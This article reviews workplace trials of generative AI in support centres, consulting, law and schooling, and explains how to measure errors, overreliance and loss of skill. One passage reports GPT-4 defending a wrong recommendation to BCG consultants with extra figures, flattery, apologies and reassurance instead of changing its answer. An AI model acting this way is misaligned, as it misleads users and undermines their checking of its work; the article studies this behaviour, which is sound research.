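# What workplace trials of generative AI show, and fail to show, about errors, overreliance and loss of skill

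## What a workplace pilot measures, and the harms in question

Generative AI is software, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text, code or images in answer to a request. Employers often test such a tool in a pilot, a time-limited trial with part of the workforce, before or during a wider rollout. Most pilots last weeks or months. Researchers have published results from customer support, consulting, office work, software development and primary care, and many of them found faster or better work. It is harder to establish whether the tools also lead people to let errors through, trust the tool too much or lose skills. The most direct workplace measurements of skill after AI use come from colonoscopy, where the tools are image-recognition systems that mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen, not generative AI.

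In an invented pilot, a city council's finance office gives 40 people an AI assistant for 12 weeks. The assistant drafts the monthly budget reports from the ledger, and a staff member reviews each draft before it goes out. At the end, the project manager sends them a questionnaire, and 34 answer. On average, they estimate that the assistant saves them 45 minutes a day, and 30 of them want to keep it. The manager reports these results and recommends buying the assistant for the whole council.

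Readers could learn very little about errors from that write-up. The manager may have logged the corrections that reviewers made, and the log may even show fewer of them each week. But the log leaves out mistakes the reviewers missed, so a falling count is equally consistent with an improving assistant and with reviewers who have stopped checking. Telling these apart requires knowing how many mistakes there were to begin with. An outsider could recheck a sample of reports against the ledger, or the evaluator could plant known mistakes in the work, called seeded errors, to see whether people catch them.

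The questionnaire is no better at measuring overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output that the person could have caught or should have checked, because people who do this mostly don't know it. A satisfaction score also misses underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right. The write-up has nothing on skill because nobody did the work with the assistant switched off. The pilot may also suffer from self-selection, which means that workers, or the tasks they submit, enter a study because of what the workers expect from AI. This would be the case if the forty volunteered because they liked the idea of AI, or saved up the jobs they thought would suit it.

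### Three ways to miss a wrong figure

Suppose the council buys the tool, and it later drafts a table in which heating costs rise by 4.2 percent. The ledger shows a rise from £212,000 to £242,000, which is 14.2 percent, but the reviewer signs the page with the error in it.

Perhaps she did not look at the number because the last two hundred drafts were fine and she had a queue. If a colleague had pointed to it, she would have seen at once that £30,000 on top of £212,000 is far more than 4 percent. This is overreliance without a loss of skill.

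Alternatively, she may have looked and missed the figure, which she would have noticed at once when she built these tables herself. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill a worker already had, after AI has taken over the practice that maintained it.

Or she joined after the assistant did and has never built such a table. This is a case of skill not formed, rather than skill lost, because AI did the work through which newcomers learn the skill. Medical authors call this "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing that term together with "deskilling" and "mis-skilling". Mis-skilling means acquiring a distorted competence by absorbing the tool's mistakes.

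These cases look the same in the council's files, because each leaves a wrong figure with a signature under it. To tell them apart, the evaluator can give the reviewer a similar page with the assistant off and tell her it contains a mistake. If she simply hadn't been looking, she will find it. If she fails, the evaluator needs her score from before the rollout to know whether she has lost the skill. A newcomer has no such score, so the evaluator needs to compare her with other newcomers who learned the job without AI. The distinction matters because a new checking routine can fix not looking, whereas a reviewer who has lost the skill needs practice and one who never learned it needs training from the start. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) draws much the same line between a reviewer who defers to an automated aid and one whose competence has deteriorated,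 and adds the expert who is still competent but has not followed the current situation.

Reviewers who stop checking a tool's work can lose the ability to check it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the accumulation of many acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable and even efficient. Skipping the arithmetic once does a reviewer no measurable harm, but a reviewer who skips it for two years goes two years without practice. Deskilling is therefore a slow harm, one that is small or invisible during a pilot and grows over months or years of use. The failure to form a skill in the first place may be slower still, since an office can rely on its experienced reviewers until they leave. The same paper calls deskilling the most visible failure of its kind, because people start to do badly on assessments they used to pass. But that decline is visible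 only if someone keeps giving the assessments, and the council never gave one.

Bainbridge (1983) described errors, overreliance and loss of skill long before generative AI, in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators don't watch effectively when a machine has worked acceptably for a long time. They also get out of practice, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time he has to take over, when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than average. Because knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback, Bainbridge passed on a concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.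 She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

Later research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid, supports the point about watching. Gan and Gan summarise 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people who use an imperfect aid miss the problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

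### Why assisted and unaided performance can part ways

Assisted performance is how well a person and the AI do a task together, while unaided performance is how well the person does it without the AI. Pilots nearly always measure assisted performance, which is reasonable enough because people will work with the AI if the employer buys the tool.

Assisted and unaided performance can move in opposite directions. Suppose the council adds a checking tool that flags 85 of every 100 wrong figures, and the reviewer on her own catches 80 percent of the mistakes she reads. If the mistakes the tool misses are no harder for her than the rest, the tool catches 85 and she catches 12 of the other 15, for a total of 97. A year later, she is out of practice and catches only 50 percent, but the supplier has improved the tool, which now flags 95. Together they catch 97.5. Assisted performance has risen by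 half a percentage point, while unaided performance has fallen by 30 points. The council would notice the fall when the tool went down, or when the ledger changed in a way the tool could not handle.

The reviewer could instead have learned from what the tool flagged. Gan and Gan point out that a single measurement taken while the assistance is present cannot distinguish these possibilities. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) make this the first principle of their review, *When AI performs, what remains?*: "Assisted performance is not retained competence." Most of the evidence they review covers minutes to weeks.

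High scores during AI use can hide poorer learning, as a school experiment with nearly 1,000 mathematics students shows. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students a chatbot that could supply answers and others a tutor that pushed them to work on the problem. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) recounts that scores in assisted practice rose by 48 percent with the chatbot and 127 percent with the tutor. In the exam that followed, without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent below students who had never had AI, while the tutor group showed no such drop.

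Some experiments have found that people work better unaided after using AI. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI can improve people's writing skill even though it reduces their effort. By contrast, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which 52 developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those who used AI learned less. Riva and colleagues report that they averaged about 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Developers who asked the AI for explanations, rather than just handing it the work, did better, though the trial did not randomise how they used it.

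A lower score on an unaided test may not mean that people have lost skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, 354 people solved twelve fraction problems, and some of these people had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The experimenters then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the comparison group solved 73 percent and skipped 11 percent. When the experimenters repeated the test with 667 people, they screened for ability and gave the comparison group a matching sidebar. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent and the comparison group 77 percent. People are unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes, so this is probably not deskilling. Some people gave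 up sooner, and Riva and colleagues caution that a drop straight after withdrawal may reflect motivation or adjustment to the changed conditions.

The closest thing to a full test at work is a three-month randomised trial with practising patent lawyers, which David Autor and Tanya Rodchenko describe in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (October 2026). It began with 133 lawyers at eleven US firms, and 91 completed everything, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Independent attorneys, who did not know which lawyers had the AI drafting assistant, scored the work. With the assistant, drafts were better by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.38 would take a lawyer from the middle of the field to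 about the 65th place in 100, counting from the bottom.)

Then everyone reviewed a patent application without AI. Lawyers who had used the assistant for three months beat the others by 0.32 standard deviations, according to *Human Advancement* (2026), from the newsletter The Signal, so there was no loss of skill on average. The advantage was 0.45 among senior lawyers. Junior lawyers, those with under seven years' experience, showed no average gain, and their scores included more strong ones and more weak ones. Yet juniors had improved the most while using the assistant. A law firm that looked only at drafts written with the assistant would have concluded that its juniors were benefiting most, and could not have seen that their average gain did not carry over to work without it. Google paid for the trial, and three months is a short part of a career, but few workplace studies have measured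 the same people's performance both with and without AI.

### How studies make their comparisons

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If a difference too large to be luck then appears, the tool caused it. The patent trial randomised people. Researchers can also randomise tasks, so that the same programmer does some with AI and others without. This takes fewer people, because each is compared with herself, but it is a poor way to detect deskilling, because any change in her skill affects her work on both kinds of task.

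Researchers can also randomise whole groups, such as clinics or teams, usually to reduce contamination, which occurs when people in the comparison group use AI anyway or learn from colleagues who do. Contamination makes the two sides of the trial more alike and so hides both benefits and harms. But randomising whole groups makes the results less precise. Patients at one clinic share its doctors and habits, so a thousand patients in ten clinics provide less information than a thousand randomised individually.

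Many firms won't assign the tool at random but do introduce it in stages, giving it to some teams in March and the rest in September. Analysts then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that got the tool with the change in a group that had not yet got it. Suppose the March teams go from 20 reports a week to 26 by summer, while the September teams go from 21 to 23. The estimated effect is 6 minus 2, or four reports a week. This estimate is right only if both sets of teams would have changed by the same amount without the tool. After September, every team has the tool, which leaves no comparison group for measuring a harm that takes two years to develop.

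A before-and-after comparison follows one set of people or workplaces across the change, with no second group, so its result also includes the effects of anything else that changed over the same period. The best-known colonoscopy study uses this design, and Gan and Gan note that it cannot by itself separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

Surveys of users are cheap and show what people believe. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. This is good evidence of widespread worry but not of lost skills, just as the council's figure of 45 minutes a day isn't evidence of the actual time.

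### Three numbers that need explaining

Suppose a hundred people are offered an assistant. Sixty use it and save 50 minutes a day each, and forty ignore it and save nothing. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between everyone offered the tool and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it, which here is 30 minutes a day. Analysts prefer this measure because the sixty chose to use the tool, perhaps because it suited their work, and counting only them would bring self-selection into a randomised trial. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment that gave half of 7,137 workers access to an assistant. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the two halves, including workers who had access but hardly opened the assistant. This is usually the useful figure for a buyer, but it can make a harm look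 small. If only the heaviest-using tenth of those offered the tool lose skill, the average loss across the whole group is a tenth of theirs.

Medical trials often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it did not. If 10 of 100 reports contain an error with the tool, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. If 20 of 100 do without it, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing 0.11 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 0.44. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the event is less common with the tool. In this example, half as many reports contain an error with the tool, but readers can easily misread 0.44 as "44 percent as many errors". The odds ratio is close to the ratio of proportions when events are rare, but the two differ widely when events are common.

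Every such estimate comes from a limited number of people, and a confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The method used to compute a 95 percent interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. When the interval includes "no difference", the study has neither shown an effect nor ruled one out, and the ends of the interval show how large a benefit or harm remains possible. Only 24 of the junior patent lawyers, for example, did the review without AI, and seven of those were in the comparison group, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). On a rough calculation that counts each lawyer as one score, a comparison of 17 people with 7 has a 95 percent interval reaching about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the estimate. "No average gain" among the juniors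 is therefore compatible with a gain as large as the seniors' and with a loss of the same size.

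## Customer support agents: a staggered rollout and its outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is one of the earliest large studies of generative AI in the workplace, and one of the few with any evidence on how workers perform unaided. It used records of 3 million support chats by 5,172 human agents, 1,636 of whom had an AI assistant for part of the period. The agents, mostly in the Philippines, help small American businesses with a large company's software. Half of their chats were about payroll and taxes or account access, and a typical chat took 40 minutes.

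The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and most agents who got it did so in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, well before ChatGPT existed. During a chat, it suggested replies or links to the company's technical documentation, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The supplier had trained it on the company's old chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It made no suggestions on topics where it had too little data. A general chatbot usually answers anyway, which gives its user more wrong answers to accept, so a low error rate with this tool would not carry over to a chatbot.

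### From staggered access to an estimate

The company could not give everyone the assistant at once because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the contract capped the number of users. In an average team, 5 percent of agents had access in October 2020 and 70 percent in January 2021. Managers chose the order in which agents got access, and not at random. Agents who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have included this existing difference in the tool's estimated effect.

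Difference-in-differences removes the head start by comparing each agent with herself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated this equation:

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems agent $i$ resolved per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season, $\alpha_i$ accounts for the agent's usual rate, and $X_{it}$ accounts for her months in the job. The variable $AI_{it}$ is 1 once she has the assistant and 0 before, so $\beta$ is the effect of access, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation.

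The estimate shrinks as these controls go in. Adjusting only for month and location gives a gain of 0.47 problems an hour. Comparing agents with themselves lowers it to 0.37, and allowing for the fact that people improve with experience lowers it to 0.30. From a starting rate of 1.97, that is a gain of 15 percent. (The 14 percent that people often quote comes from the working paper Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2023.)

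The estimate still rests on the method's usual assumption that the groups would have changed alike without the tool. Four other estimators designed for staggered rollouts give gains of 0.22 to 0.58 problems an hour (roughly 11 to 29 percent). The gain therefore looks real, but its size is less certain than one would think from the 15 percent figure alone. The company had also run a small randomised pilot in August 2020. The researchers did not know who was in its comparison group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the tool with everyone who did not yet have it, and found a gain of 0.20 problems an hour.

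Newcomers benefited most. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour with the assistant, while those with more than a year in the job improved very little. Similarly, the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier performance improved by 36 percent, while the highest fifth did not improve. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. All of these gains were measured while agents had access to the assistant.

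### What the company's quality figures could reveal

Average quality hardly changed. The share of chats resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to +3.1, so a large average fall is unlikely. The net promoter score, the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not, fell by 0.1 from 80. Customers asked to speak to a manager almost a quarter less often, although the data do not include whether a manager stepped in. Customers' messages became friendlier by half a standard deviation on an automated score of tone. Subcontractors did not record quality for all their agents, so the resolution figures cover only a little over half of the monthly records.

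The company calculated resolution with an algorithm that used the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts with the company, so the score should reflect some errors. For example, if an agent gives the wrong steps for a login problem, the customer still can't log in and will probably come back, which should lower the score.

A wrong answer can appear in the company's figures as a quick, successful chat if the customer believes it. Suppose a bakery owner asks how to set up pay for a new worker, and the agent, following the AI's suggestion, tells her to enter him as a contractor when the law counts him as an employee. The software accepts the entry. The owner thanks the agent, gives a good rating and has no reason to ask for a manager. Months later she gets a letter from the tax office, and she may well take it to her accountant rather than back to the support chat.

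The study has no check of agents' answers against correct ones, so it cannot show whether such errors became more or less common. Satisfaction, tone and requests for a manager are especially weak evidence about errors, because the supplier had trained the assistant to favour empathetic replies. Those measures could improve because agents sounded kinder, even if their accuracy did not change.

The one sign of harm was a small but statistically significant drop in resolution rates and customer satisfaction among the most skilled fifth of agents and, separately, among those with more than a year in the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations may have distracted these agents or led them to send an adequate reply rather than work out a better one.

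Regression to the mean could also produce a decline among the most skilled. Some agents rank at the top partly because they had a lucky few months, and their scores then fall back toward their usual level whatever tool they use. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, but they checked problems resolved per hour, not the quality measures that fell. The decline among long-serving agents is harder to explain this way, because that group is defined by time in the job, not past scores.

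### Agents followed more suggestions as time passed

On average, agents followed 38 percent of suggestions. Those who followed the fewest in their first month followed under 20 percent, and by the fifth month they had raised that rate by more than half. Agents with over a year in the job began at 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for the newest agents, and caught up within five months. Agents who followed more suggestions at the start also sped up more, but because they chose how many to follow, this may partly reflect differences between the agents.

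Adherence may have risen because agents found the suggestions useful, or because they were checking them less. The best agents increased their adherence as fast as everyone else, although the assistant did little for their productivity and the quality of their work declined slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility that some agents were relying on the assistant too much. Their data don't show whether this happened, because adherence is the share of all suggestions that agents followed, whether right or wrong.

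The best agents' chats also supply many of the examples that train the assistant, so if these agents increasingly send customers its suggestions, later versions have fewer new solutions to learn from. The researchers found no sign of decline, since agents who joined late and used a newer version gained about as much in their first month as early joiners. But any decline would be slow, and the main rollout took only a few months.

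### What happened when the software failed

The evidence on how agents perform without the tool comes from outages. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats that got no suggestions rose that morning from the usual 30 to 40 percent to nearly 100 percent. Other outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, meaning that something outside the researchers' control changes people's circumstances in a way that has little to do with who they are. Outages are useful here because the agents didn't know they were coming and couldn't choose to work without the tool only when they felt confident.

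Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the supplier's incident reports to identify outages, when a significant share of chats lost the assistant's suggestions. They compared the length of chats during outages with the length of chats from before the agents had the assistant, adjusting for the agent, the calendar month and time in the job. Then they sorted the outage chats by how many weeks the agent had been using the assistant.

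If agents had been losing skill, their chats during outages should have taken longer than their chats before they had the tool, and the gap should have grown with exposure. If they had relied on the tool without learning or forgetting anything, they should have returned to their old speed. If they had learned from it, they should have stayed faster than before, even without it.

When the software was working, chats, which averaged 42 minutes, were about 4 minutes shorter from the first week. During outages in the first few weeks of use, chat length was not clearly different from before. During outages six to nine weeks after an agent got the assistant, chats were between 4.7 and 8.7 minutes shorter than before. These gains appeared among the third of agents who had followed the most suggestions at the start, while the third who had followed the fewest showed no consistent improvement. The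 researchers conclude that part of the productivity gain was lasting learning. An agent might try a suggested question, see that it gets to the problem sooner, and keep asking it. Before the assistant, agents got most of their coaching in a short weekly session with a manager.

During outages, agents still handled chats faster than they had before getting the assistant. This is evidence against rapid deskilling in this job, since agents who had lost skill would be unlikely to work faster than before. It is weaker evidence of learning than it first appears. The time saved during outages did not keep growing with exposure. It fell to 4.4 minutes in week ten and 2.0 in week twelve, and the last figure is indistinguishable from zero. In several weeks, agents saved more time when the assistant was down than when it was working, which is odd if the assistant helped and suggests that the outages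 happened to coincide with easier chats. The agents who followed the most suggestions were also speeding up before they got the assistant. Their chats were 2 to 4 minutes longer six to ten weeks beforehand than just beforehand, so some of the later improvement may be the same trend continuing. Finally, some chats during outages may have had suggestions, because a failure did not always affect everyone.

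The bigger limit is that the researchers could measure only speed in the outage analysis, because the company recorded resolution rates by month, not by chat. The best agents ask more questions at the start to avoid solving the wrong problem. An agent who had lost that habit might finish sooner, which would look like learning in this analysis.

The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the assistant kept newcomers from developing skills. A newcomer could learn less with the assistant than she would have without it and still be faster than in her first weeks. The adjustment for time in the job solves this problem only if it correctly estimates how fast she would have improved without the assistant. The outage results also do not separate beginners from veterans, who have the most skill to lose.

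An outage of an hour or two also tests agents who were using the tool that morning. They support a stable product with recurring questions, so a few remembered phrases help a lot. Consultants in a later experiment did not retain the skills they had shown with AI. A company can plan a period without AI that is long enough to show which skills fade, but it cannot prolong an outage for that purpose. It could still have reviewers check the accuracy of a sample of chats from the hours when the tool was down.

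Outages since then have affected many more people. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and other services. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who had to do without such tools, starts from the idea that people see how much they depend on a technology when it breaks. Diaries are good for recording that dependence, but they may miss a decline in someone's ability to spot mistakes, because people can't write down mistakes they don't notice.

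### Later trials at Alibaba

Two randomised trials at the Chinese company Alibaba have better comparison groups than the American study, but they are much shorter. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, about half of whom had an assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. In the intention-to-treat analysis, it shortened chats by 1.1 percent and raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, 38 percent overall, did not change, and the confidence interval rules out a change of more than about half a percentage point. Ratings rose slightly even though the service solved problems no more often, which is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

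This trial also comes closest to measuring overreliance. Ni and colleagues checked whether the assistant's diagnosis matched the problem category the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated fifth of agents used 40 percent of matching suggestions and 37 percent of mismatched ones, while the highest-rated fifth used 20 and 16 percent. The researchers read this as selective use, but the gaps are small, and the lowest-rated agents used mismatched suggestions almost as often as matching ones. Some mismatched suggestions were only generic offers of help, so a mismatch doesn't prove an error. The measure can also miss errors, because an agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis may record it as the category, which makes it count as a match. Over the four weeks, agents sent more and more suggestions unedited, while the share they edited first stayed about the same.

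As in the American study, the best agents seemed to do worse with the assistant. Ratings in the top fifth fell by an estimated 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues attribute this to top agents spending more time in other chats. But the average rating of top agents with the assistant fell by only 0.16 points, so the estimate implies that similar agents without it improved. That is puzzling, because one would expect agents picked for high ratings to slip back a little. The published table lists no separate time trend for each performance group. If the analysis left out those trends, regression to the mean could account for much of the decline, and for much of the large gain among the lowest-rated agents.

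In the other trial, the AI answered some customers itself and the agents supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed 647 agents for 17 days in August 2024. Ratings fell substantially on the chats the AI was allowed to handle, although repeat contacts changed little. Agents recovered well when the system handed them a problem it could not solve. They did less well when it called them in because the customer was already annoyed, and in those chats they wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Agents partly prevented this when they stepped in earlier, on their own judgement. Bainbridge described a similar difficulty in process plants. Wang and colleagues warn that a job consisting only of such supervision might erode skill over time. They could not test this in 17 days, and no comparison group remained afterwards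 because Alibaba gave the system to all its agents the day after the trial ended, as it had done with the earlier assistant.

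## Consultants: errors where the AI is wrong, and what remains without it

In the support studies, nobody knew which of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so researchers could not count how often agents accepted a wrong one. An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, avoided this problem by giving some consultants a business case that the researchers knew GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would get wrong. A year later, a second experiment at the firm gave consultants ChatGPT for technical work outside their training, then asked them questions they had to answer without it.

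*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment, run in May and June 2023. The 758 participants, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants below management level, volunteered after an email from the chief executive, and most were early in their careers. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two sets of tasks and to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. Taking part counted towards the annual bonus, and supervisors were told who was in the top fifth.

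The "jagged frontier" in the title is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it.

### Eighteen tasks that suited GPT-4

About half the consultants (385) had 90 minutes to develop a new shoe. They worked through up to 18 tasks, such as proposing ten shoe ideas for a neglected sport, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of the tasks than those without it, reached the last one about 25 percent sooner, and received quality ratings about 32 percent higher.

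The researchers chose these tasks after checking that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple requests, so the gains show what the tool can do on work that suits it, not on a consultant's average day. The ratings also provide little information about errors, because business students scored the answers for creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness without an answer key. One task was to list competing shoe companies, and the graders could easily have missed a plausible but irrelevant name. Product design students with footwear experience graded all 18 tasks again and found even larger gains, so the result does not depend on graders who knew nothing about shoes.

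Weaker consultants seemed to benefit most, as the newest support agents did. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that the lower half improved by 31 percent and the upper half by 11 percent. But the researchers compared AI users' ratings on the shoe tasks with their ratings on the first task, and used those same first ratings to split the consultants into halves. Some of the gap is therefore probably regression to the mean.

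### A case with a misleading spreadsheet

The other 373 consultants advised Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. They had up to an hour to write the chief executive a note recommending which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They worked from a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders.

The researchers and BCG staff started from the kind of case the firm uses in job interviews and designed a task that consultants would do well but GPT-4 would do badly without close guidance. They made the spreadsheet look complete but put details in the interviews that changed what its figures meant. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. Anyone who pasted in the instructions and the evidence would get a well-argued recommendation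 for the wrong brand. The researchers tested several versions beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would fail in this way.

The researchers could measure overreliance because they knew what GPT-4 tended to recommend, and could see from the group without AI how many consultants could find the right brand by themselves. In ordinary work, an evaluator who sees a wrong recommendation doesn't know whether the AI suggested it or whether the consultant would have made the same mistake alone.

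| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality rating (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence rating (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

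Across the two AI groups, 65 percent of consultants recommended the right brand, 19 percentage points fewer than the 84.5 percent who did so without AI. A rough calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 28 points. (The paper's abstract gives the fall as "19%", but the relative fall is 23 percent.) Wrong recommendations more than doubled, from about 16 in every 100 consultants to 35.

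So, on net, about 19 in 100 consultants got the case wrong with AI but would have got it right alone. If GPT-4 also helped a few people who would otherwise have failed, it misled more than 19 in 100. Deskilling can't explain the result, because all of these consultants had just done a similar case without AI. The AI groups also weren't short of time. They finished with about half of their hour unused, even though BCG does not reward consultants for finishing before a deadline.

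Graders who did not know the right answer rated the notes written with AI as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. Wrong notes from AI users scored about 7 out of 10, while right notes from consultants without AI scored 6. Only 20 people without AI chose the wrong brand, so the estimated effect of AI on wrong notes is imprecise. Still, a partner at the firm who judged the notes by how well they were argued would have preferred many of the wrong ones, and a company that used such ratings to measure quality in a pilot would have recorded an improvement.

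Training seems not to have helped, and may have done harm. Consultants with the training got the brand case right 60 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those with GPT-4 alone. This difference could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of training to 22 points against it. The trained group also spent less time on the case, and that difference is statistically clear. On the shoe tasks, the same training slightly improved quality. A plausible explanation is that it taught people to get more out of GPT-4, which is useful when the answer is good but doesn't help them spot a bad one. Firms often propose training as the remedy for overreliance, so they should test whether theirs makes people better at noticing wrong answers, not only at writing requests.

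### Asking the tool to check itself

Later papers on the same case look at what the consultants typed. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) divides the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 into three types. "Cyborgs", 60 percent, went back and forth with the AI throughout the work. "Self-automators", 27 percent, handed over the whole job and changed little or nothing in the result. "Centaurs", 14 percent, did the analysis themselves and used the AI for particular pieces of it. For example, one consultant asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

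The centaurs were the most accurate, but their way of working may not be the reason. Consultants chose how to work, and stronger analysts may have felt less need to delegate. The group was also small, with about 34 of the 244 consultants (14 percent). A firm could test whether the approach improves accuracy by randomly assigning some consultants to do the core analysis themselves.

Candelon and colleagues also conclude that self-automators built no skill while centaurs deepened theirs. That may be true, but participants did an unaided task only before the AI task, so the conclusion is inferred from how they worked. Half an hour is also very little time to gain or miss much expertise.

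Some cyborgs tried to check the AI's answer by asking GPT-4 to validate its own work, and its confident justification of a wrong answer sometimes convinced them. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers on the brand case. At first, GPT-4 produced more figures and analysis to support the same recommendation. When consultants pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but usually the same conclusion. Further questions produced a wider mix of arguments and reassurance.

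All of the answers a consultant gets this way come from the system that missed the clue, and none requires her to reopen the interview file. The exchange can still feel like careful checking, because she has asked several hard questions and received a detailed answer to each. Walsh passes on the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to use a separate AI system to criticise the first one's output. On the brand case, checking facts would work if it led people back to the interviews, and using a second system would work only if that system detected what GPT-4 had missed.

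The study of 72 consultants had no comparison group in which the AI readily backed down, so it can't show how many extra errors the persuasion caused. It does show why a log of how much people question the tool is a poor measure of oversight. Edit rates have a similar weakness because, as Candelon and colleagues point out, someone who accepts the first draft and someone who accepts the tenth after a long argument can look identical in the data.

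### From one case to ordinary work

The brand case shows that capable people, working in their own field with money and reputation at stake, can do worse because they have AI. It does not show how often this happens at BCG or anywhere else. The researchers used a single misleading case and designed it to mislead. Suppose the AI adds 19 wrong answers per 100 tasks of this kind and none elsewhere:

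*If 1 percent of tasks are like the brand case, AI adds 0.01 × 19 ≈ 0.2 wrong answers per 100 tasks; if 20 percent are, it adds 0.20 × 19 = 3.8.*

The second figure is twenty times the first, and nothing in the experiment helps a firm choose between them. It would also have to subtract any errors that AI prevents on the firm's other tasks.

A firm could estimate how often the tool is wrong on the firm's own work. It would draw a random sample of finished tasks whose right answers it now knows, run them through the tool as staff normally would, and count the errors. It could then give some of the tasks the tool got wrong to staff with and without the tool, as the BCG experiment did, and see how many each group gets right. It should mix in tasks that the tool gets right, because otherwise staff may learn to distrust every answer and the test will miss underreliance. People may also treat set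 tasks differently from their daily work. Planting errors in live work is one way around this.

The 19-point figure might not apply to real work either. The consultants had no client, whereas on a real project a manager might ask what the interviews said, or a client might see at once that the recommendation was wrong. The experimenters also supplied the AI, which may have led people to expect it to be useful for the task. For both reasons, the experiment probably overstates the harm. But the consultants also knew that their firm was evaluating their work, and they had only one case to read, so people with several other deadlines might check less.

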